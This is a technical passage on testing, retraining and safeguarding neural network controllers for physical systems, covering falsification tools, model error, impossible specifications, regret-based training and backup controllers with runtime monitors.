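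Pedrielli and colleagues calculated the intervals in the table from the variation between the 50 runs, not from this theorem. Such an interval does not account for an error that every run shares. If all the runs miss the same failing region, every estimate is zero and the interval has zero width.

This seems to have happened in a later competition. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Part-X's interval for the failing volume was exactly zero to zero for several requirements for which other tools found violations. For one requirement on a line of five cars, Part-X gave this interval even though it had itself found violations in nine of ten runs. For the F-16, it found no crash and gave the same interval, but four other tools found a crash in every run. The competition's checking program did not support the F-16 model, so a difference in set-up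 might explain that case.

Part-X can also analyse simulations that another falsifier has already run. In a retraining loop, it could reuse the last search, which found no failures, without running more simulations. It could not reuse earlier searches because they tested different weights.

### The same requirement with different tools

The 2025 competition also shows how much an empty search depends on the tool. As in 2026, most tools had ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations per requirement. The table shows the number of successful runs on three requirements for which the tools could choose the shape of the input signals:

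| Tool | Car stays below a speed of 120 | Last two of five cars keep their distance | Steam condenser holds its pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 0 | 0 | not run |
| ATheNA | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ForeSee | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| FReaK | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ConBO-LS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Part-X | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On the steam condenser, which has a neural network controller, FReaK found a violation after 45 simulations on average, while every other tool tested on it found none. FReaK uses its simulations to build an approximate model of the system, computes which states that model can reach, and tests the worst trajectory on the original system. ConBO-LS, a form of Bayesian optimisation, was at a disadvantage because it split its 1,500 simulations among all of a system's requirements.

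FReaK did not do best on every benchmark. No tool reported a violation for the condenser when the rules fixed the shape of its input signal. No tool found one for SB2 either, an artificial benchmark that Khandait and colleagues recommend as a challenge for future competitions.

If a tool finds a known failure in seven of ten runs, repeating the search with new random choices helps, because three independent searches would all miss the failure with probability 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. But if the tool's method is unsuited to the problem, more runs add little, and it is better to use a different kind of search.

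These success rates probably overstate how well the tools would do on a newly retrained controller. ATheNA used search hints written after each system had been reverse-engineered. FlexiFal used an amount of training data chosen by trial and error, in search of the smallest amount that still led to a counterexample. An engineer cannot tune a falsifier this way for a newly retrained controller, because nobody knows whether there is a failure to find. The engineer can instead run the falsifier on controllers from earlier rounds, whose failures are known, but the success rate will still be optimistic if the remaining failures are rarer.

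FalConN, a falsifier that Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) present in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, is designed for systems on which each experiment is expensive. It fits a neural network to the system's motion, converts the network into a formula, and computes the input that should violate the requirement most severely. It then tries this input on the original system. If the input does not cause a violation, FalConN adds the result to the data and fits the model again.

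Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on a levitating magnet with a neural network controller, allowing ten experiments per run. On the hardest requirement, it found a counterexample in six of ten runs, after 4.8 experiments on average. The other four runs ended without one, although the requirement can be violated. In 2025, FReaK succeeded in all ten of its runs but needed an average of 192 simulations. Kötz and colleagues did not count violations that occurred when their optimiser had failed to converge. That is reasonable for judging the method, but a retraining loop should use any violation it finds.

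### From the model to the real system

A passed test or a completed proof applies to the model used, and the real system may still fail if its behaviour differs from the model's by more than the margin. In one of the counterexamples of Kötz and colleagues, the learned model predicted a robustness of −2.13, while the original system gave −2.014. Both values are negative, so both indicate a failure, but the same error of about 0.12 could hide a failure if the model predicted a robustness of +0.1.

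Small errors can grow during a run. Suppose the model's prediction is wrong by at most d at each step, and the closed loop enlarges any existing difference by a factor of up to a. After T steps the total error is at most

d(1 + a + a² + ... + a^(T−1)) = d(a^T − 1)/(a − 1)

For a = 1.1 and T = 35, this is 271d. An error of only 0.0001 per step could reach 0.027 by the end, more than the largest margin the quadrotor could achieve, 0.025. If the closed loop does not enlarge differences, the same errors add up to only 0.0035. A controller that reduces deviations is therefore easier to transfer to a real system.

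A simulation can also miss what happens between its time steps. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's vehicle can move 0.25 units in one step, so it can cut across a corner of the obstacle with no recorded position inside it. In the 2025 competition, the tool FalCAuN reported violations that the checking program could not confirm, partly because FalCAuN ignores some of the behaviour between sampled times.

With sensor noise, the controller may pass from a starting state in one run and fail from the same state in the next. A random test can account for this by drawing new noise for every run. The formula ln(1/δ)/n then bounds the probability that a run fails, provided that the simulated noise resembles the real noise. A grid of noise-free simulations does not cover this variation. In the F-16 problem, crashes occurred from 2,338.4 feet but apparently not from 2,338.5 feet, a difference of 3 centimetres.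 No aircraft altimeter is that accurate, so a proof for the higher altitude would be useless in practice without a larger margin.

Disturbances such as wind enlarge the search space. A gust with two components at each of 35 time steps adds 70 variables to the starting state, far too many for a grid. A random test needs no more runs than before, but it will rarely draw a sequence of gusts that causes a failure. A directed falsifier can search for such a sequence, and a verifier can sometimes prove that no disturbance up to a given size causes a failure. Neither result covers a stronger gust, a worn motor or anything else outside the set the engineer specified.

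Tests on the real system avoid the model error, and the same statistical limit applies if the test conditions are a random sample of those in use. But such tests are expensive, and ten successful flights are only enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

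## When retraining cannot satisfy the specification

The loop of Yaghoubi and Fainekos ends in failure when retraining makes no more progress and the newest counterexample still violates the specification. Yaghoubi lists four possible causes:

- The specification cannot be satisfied from the whole initial set.
- The current state does not contain enough information to choose the right action, so the controller needs more inputs or a memory.
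- The network's architecture is unsuitable.
- No suitable weights lie near the current ones.

Each cause has a different remedy. If the specification is impossible, the engineer has to change the task, but if the weights are in a poor region, training again from different initial weights may be enough. The algorithm in the thesis doesn't help the engineer choose, because it returns only the word "failure", not the cause, the final weights or the starting state it could not correct. It may even report failure when none of the four causes applies, if every step it tried was too long. The six unfinished runs of Clavière and colleagues are just as hard to interpret.

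### Satisfying each start and satisfying all of them

The first cause covers two different situations, because "the specification can be satisfied" can mean either of these:

1. For every start in X0, some sequence of actions satisfies the specification.
2. Some single set of weights W satisfies the specification from every start in X0.

The second statement implies the first, but the first does not imply the second. Suppose a controller with one weight w has robustness w − 0.6 from start A and 0.4 − w from start B:

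| w | Robustness from A | Robustness from B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The controller satisfies the specification from start A only when w is above 0.6 and from start B only when w is below 0.4, so no value of w works for both. The two robustness values always add up to −0.2, which means the lower one can never exceed −0.1. Retraining on both starts ends at w = 0.5, where the controller fails from both.

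A more flexible controller often resolves such a conflict. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) proves that one controller can stay safe from every initial condition where some controller can, provided that the task is only to avoid unsafe states, the system is deterministic, and the controller can be any function of the full state and all the conditions that vary between runs. This holds because every state from which safety is still possible has at least one action that keeps it possible, and the controller can choose that action wherever the trajectory began.

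A neural network controller's action normally changes continuously with the state, and this alone can make a task impossible. Suppose a car drives at constant speed towards an obstacle that extends 1.5 m to each side of the centre line. The car starts up to 1 m off the centre line and can move sideways by at most 2 m before it reaches the obstacle. Every starting position has a safe route, but a car that starts 1 m to either side can only pass on that side. If the controller and the physics are both continuous, the car's position on reaching the obstacle is a continuous function of its starting position. The car must therefore hit the obstacle from at least one starting position in between.

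A larger network can narrow the band of failing starts but cannot remove it. Retraining could keep finding counterexamples in an ever thinner band, and in that case the spacing argument for termination fails. A controller that switches abruptly between two steering rules would solve the problem, as could one with policy cells, like those that ReachECO repairs.

Missing information causes a similar conflict. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the controller. The goal is to the left in one and to the right in the other, and the controller scores 1 for reaching it and −1 for choosing the wrong side. Each maze is trivial on its own, but no controller can reliably solve both. Memory would not help, because the controller observes nothing before the turn that differs between the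 mazes, so it would need a sensor that detects the goal.

### A start from which every controller fails

Some starts are impossible for any controller. A car that brakes at a m/s² from a speed of v m/s needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. With braking of 8 m/s² and an obstacle 40 m ahead, the highest speed from which it can stop is √(2 × 8 × 40), or about 25.3 m/s. If the specification requires the distance to the obstacle to stay positive, and the simulation lets the car carry on through the obstacle, the best possible robustness is 40 − v²/16:

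| Starting speed | Stopping distance | Best possible robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 15 |
| 25 m/s | 39.1 m | 0.9 |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | −16.3 |

If the initial set includes speeds up to 30 m/s, the worst-case robustness cannot exceed −16.3. Two controllers that brake fully from 30 m/s have the same worst case even if, from 20 m/s, one stops safely and the other runs 10 m past the obstacle, so the objective does not favor the safer one. A pass-or-fail score makes the problem worse because, as So and colleagues point out, every controller then has the same worst-case score.

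Impossible starts also weaken training on the other starts. Suppose the current controller brakes fully from 30 m/s but slightly late from 20 m/s, so that its robustness values are −16.25 and −0.5. The failure from 20 m/s is easy to correct, but Yaghoubi's soft minimum, with a sharpness of α = 1, gives that start a weight of e^(−15.75), or about 0.00000014. The start at 30 m/s gets nearly all the weight and contributes no useful gradient, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. The update to the network's parameters is therefore about seven million times smaller than it would be without the impossible start. Even if the other failures were corrected, the algorithm would report failure as soon as retraining on the impossible start made no progress.

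*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of breakdown with a simulated hopping robot. An opponent learned to minimize the robot's reward by disturbing its joints. The robot could still learn while the researchers limited the opponent's strength. When they removed the limit after 300 training iterations, the opponent made the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

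Training on impossible tasks can also teach a controller to give up. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to search for a hidden goal on a small platform surrounded by lava. A controller lost 1 point for each step and 15 for stepping into lava, even if the goal was there. An opponent that chose the worst goal positions always put the goal in the lava. The controller learned to jump into the lava at once, because it would have lost more points by searching the platform first. Controllers trained with random goal positions learned to do the same, because most positions were in the lava.

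### Training on regret

One way to keep impossible starts from dominating training is to measure how much the controller could still improve. The regret of a controller at a given start is the best score that any controller could achieve there minus the current controller's score. Using the car again, with invented scores for the current controller:

| Starting speed | Best possible robustness | Current robustness | Regret |
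|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 15 | −0.5 | 15.5 |
| 25 m/s | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 30 m/s | −16.3 | −16.3 | 0 |

Worst-case training would focus on 30 m/s, where no improvement is possible, whereas training on the highest regret would focus on 20 m/s and correct the avoidable failure.

But a controller can have high regret at a start where it satisfies the specification. If the robustness were 3 from 20 m/s and −1 from 25 m/s, the regrets would be 12 and 1.9, so training would focus on 20 m/s, where the controller already succeeds. A pass-or-fail score avoids this, because regret is then 1 if the controller fails where success is possible and 0 otherwise. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the highest regret produces a controller that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that the scores for success and failure are far enough apart and that a single controller can succeed from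 all the solvable starts. The T-shaped mazes violate the second condition.

Beukman and colleagues demonstrate this case with mazes. In the T-shaped mazes, a controller that guesses scores 0 on average and the best possible score is 1, so its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. The other mazes are solvable but have a regret of at most 0.9. A program that always selects the maze with the highest regret therefore keeps choosing T-shaped mazes and neglects the ones where the controller could improve. To fix this, Beukman and colleagues train the controller in stages. After each stage, they fix its behaviour in the situations that arise in the scenarios already used, then minimise the highest regret over the remaining scenarios.

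In practice, nobody knows the best possible score for every start, so programs have to estimate it. Dennis and colleagues train a second controller on the same scenarios and use its score as the estimate. An opponent designs scenarios to maximise the difference between the two controllers' scores. An impossible scenario produces no difference, since both controllers fail. On a difficult labyrinth not used in training, controllers trained this way succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for those trained against a worst-case opponent.

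This estimate goes wrong if a scenario is possible but too hard for either controller. Both then fail, the estimated regret is zero, and the scenario looks impossible. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, accept a similar risk. Their score favours scenarios that turn out worse than the controller's predictions, but they set it to zero for any scenario the controller has never solved. This excludes impossible scenarios, along with solvable ones that need more training. Another method they describe scores each scenario by p(1 − p), where p is the current success rate. This score is highest when p is 50 per cent and also falls to zero for a scenario the controller has never solved.

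### Learning which starts are possible

So and colleagues try to find the possible starts while training the controller. They write the problem as

maximise the size of Θ′ subject to: some controller stays safe in every scenario in Θ′

where Θ′ is a subset of the scenarios, and each scenario specifies a starting state and conditions such as the grip of the road. In a deterministic system, one safe run proves that safety is possible in that scenario. A failed run proves nothing, since a better controller might have succeeded.

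Feasibility-Guided Exploration keeps a list of every scenario in which any controller so far has stayed safe, and trains a classifier on a mixture of this list and the latest runs. Suppose an earlier controller solved a scenario but the current one always fails in it. If the classifier were trained only on the latest runs, it would learn a probability of 0 that the scenario is possible. If the list and the latest runs each supply half the data, and the scenario is equally common in both, it learns a probability of 0.5. An impossible scenario is never labeled "safe", so an ideal classifier gives it a probability of 0, though a trained classifier can still make mistakes.

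Training then draws on the original distribution, scenarios that the classifier labels impossible, and scenarios that were once solved but that the current controller handles badly. Without the scenarios labelled impossible, a weak controller would never train on the difficult ones, and the classifier would keep labelling them impossible. In one task, a hopping robot had to recover from a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot was safe elsewhere, the method devoted about a third of its training scenarios to the gap and eventually solved it.

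The method covered over 50 per cent more challenging starts than the best earlier method. In all but the simplest of the main tasks, when only one method could solve a scenario, it was nearly always this one. An engineer who had tried only the other methods might have classified those scenarios as impossible. More scenarios may be solvable than So and colleagues reported, because they counted a scenario as possible only if at least one of the methods had solved it.

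### Testing for the cause

After a failed retraining, an engineer can run the following tests, roughly in order of cost:

| Test | What success establishes | What remains possible after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise the actions for the failing start alone | The specification can be satisfied from that start | The optimiser got stuck, or the start is impossible |
| Train the network on that start alone | The network can handle that start by itself | Training got stuck, or the network or its inputs are unsuitable |
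| Train on the whole sample set from other weights | The earlier training was in a poor region | More restarts might succeed |
| Enlarge the network and retrain | A controller exists for these starts | The starts may conflict whatever the size |
| Add memory or inputs and retrain | A controller exists for these starts | The new inputs may be the wrong ones, or training got stuck |
| Compute the states from which failure is unavoidable | If the start is among them, no controller with the allowed actions can succeed | The computed set may be incomplete |

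All these results apply to the model, and the engineer should check every success with exact robustness.

The first test removes the network and searches for the controls directly. For Yaghoubi and Fainekos's quadrotor, the optimiser chooses three controls at each of 35 time steps, or 105 numbers. If it finds a sequence that satisfies the specification, success from that initial condition is possible. If it doesn't, such a sequence may still exist, because the optimiser may have settled on a poor route, such as one that passes an obstacle on the blocked side. Repeating the search from different initial trajectories makes this less likely, but no number of failed attempts proves that success is impossible.

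A proof that the specification cannot be satisfied has to rule out every possible sequence of actions. The braking formula does this with a single calculation, and similar limits on speed, turning or fuel are worth checking before running any optimisation. If the model and the predicates are linear, a mixed-integer solver can also prove that no sequence works, provided it finishes.

Getting a reliable answer from training on a single start can take many training runs. To estimate which disturbances their simulated robots could handle, Lanier and colleagues tested 121 settings and trained seven controllers for each, or 847 training runs per robot. Even then, a low average score showed only that this training method had not succeeded.

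If the network can handle every stored start alone but not all of them together, the engineer can look for the conflict by retraining with one start left out at a time. The quadrotor's final training sample set had eight starts, so this would take eight training runs. If training succeeds without one of the starts, the conflict probably involves that start, but training could also have succeeded because a smaller set is easier to train on.

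Failed restarts are only statistical evidence that retraining cannot satisfy the specification. A success rate of 10 per cent per restart would still be useful, but at that rate ten independent restarts would all fail 35 per cent of the time.

An engineer can enlarge the network without changing its behaviour by setting the output weights of the new neurons to zero. Retraining then starts from the same controller, with more parameters to adjust.

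It makes sense to try adding a single input before adding a recurrent network. In the task of visiting two goals in order, this input could record whether the vehicle has visited the first goal. To check whether the controller is missing information, the engineer can search the successful trajectories from the first test for nearly identical measurements followed by very different actions. Such a pair suggests that information is missing but doesn't prove it, because both actions might work in both cases.

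The last test can prove that a start is impossible, but it becomes impractical with more than a few state variables because the usual solvers divide the state space into a grid, which grows too large. ReachECO computes only part of the set, so an answer of UNKNOWN does not prove that a start is impossible.

### Changing the task or the controller

If a start is impossible, the simplest response is to remove it from the initial set. The engineer has to remove a whole region, or the falsifier will return a start right beside the first. For the car, the new initial set could exclude every speed above 25 m/s. This is useful only if something, such as a speed limiter, prevents the real car from encountering the obstacle at a higher speed. Changing the equipment can sometimes avoid the restriction. If the sensors detected the obstacle at 57 m instead of 40 m, the car could stop from 30 m/s.

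Removing a start because training failed on it may hide a weak controller. Methods that train a controller together with a stability proof carry a similar risk, since they determine the guaranteed region during training. Junnarkar and colleagues stop training once the region no longer grows, but another controller might still succeed from starts outside it. If engineers record each excluded start and the reason for excluding it, they can test it again after improving the controller. In the meantime, a partly repaired controller like those produced by ISAR can be useful if a program checks the starting state before each run.

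Relaxing the requirement may achieve less than expected. Suppose the engineer accepts a collision at up to 5 m/s. The highest permitted starting speed then rises only from 25.3 m/s to √(640 + 25) ≈ 25.8 m/s. From 30 m/s, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 16 m/s. Allowing the car to leave its lane and steer around the obstacle might help much more, but it would risk hitting something else. Whoever is responsible for the system's safety has to decide whether the weaker requirement is acceptable.

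Sometimes the impossible requirement comes from the controller's design instead of the task. The barrier layer of Liu and colleagues can impose constraints that no action satisfies, and in the first version this could end training early. The task may still be solvable under less restrictive constraints.

Changing the type of controller keeps the original task but usually means repeating the tests and proofs. Larger networks and networks with memory can be harder to verify. A controller that switches between two networks also needs a check that small measurement errors near the switching boundary do not make it switch back and forth.

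### Handing over to a backup controller

An engineer can also deploy the imperfect network with a second controller that takes over before a failure. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual design, called the Simplex architecture, as a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller needs safety properties that engineers can establish over a defined range of operation. It doesn't have to be able to do the whole task.

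The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a collision. Suppose the backup brakes at 8 m/s² and the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop and may travel another 2 m before the next check, so the monitor has to hand over control at a gap of 27 m, assuming the network does not accelerate in the meantime. If engineers have proved the backup safe only for braking at 5 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 40 m and the handover has to happen at 42 m. The network then has 15 m less in which it might avoid the obstacle itself. At 30 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, neither backup can prevent a collision.

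*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this loss of freedom by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers, calculating during the run where each is safe under the current conditions, and switching between them if necessary. In the paper's tests, the system stayed safe under injected faults and also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

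A monitor can also intervene too early because it ignores the network's plan. Suppose the network is about to change lanes around a slower car, but the backup can only brake. The monitor may switch to the backup because braking will soon be too late, even though the lane change would have been safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies this problem in three existing methods. One of them, gatekeeper, can adjust when it switches to the backup, which lets the main controller run for substantially longer.

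Some designs use a filter that corrects individual actions instead of handing over control completely. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, a safe action to choose, and a fallback in case its optimisation fails. Jäger and colleagues add that these filters can chatter, or switch rapidly between actions.

A backup may also preserve safety without completing the task. A drone whose backup lands it before it reaches the goal can satisfy "always avoid the wall" and still violate "eventually reach the goal". *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same distinction for cars and checks separately whether a command leaves enough budget to visit all the required checkpoints. If the specification requires the goal, the engineer has to prove that the backup can reach it too, or accept a weaker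 requirement whenever the backup takes over.

If no backup can cover the failing starts and nothing can keep the system away from them, the engineer should not deploy the controller for that task. The engineer then loses the use of the system, but the loss may be small if a slower controller can already do the job. Model predictive control, for example, might be too slow for a fast drone but quick enough for the same drone at half the speed.
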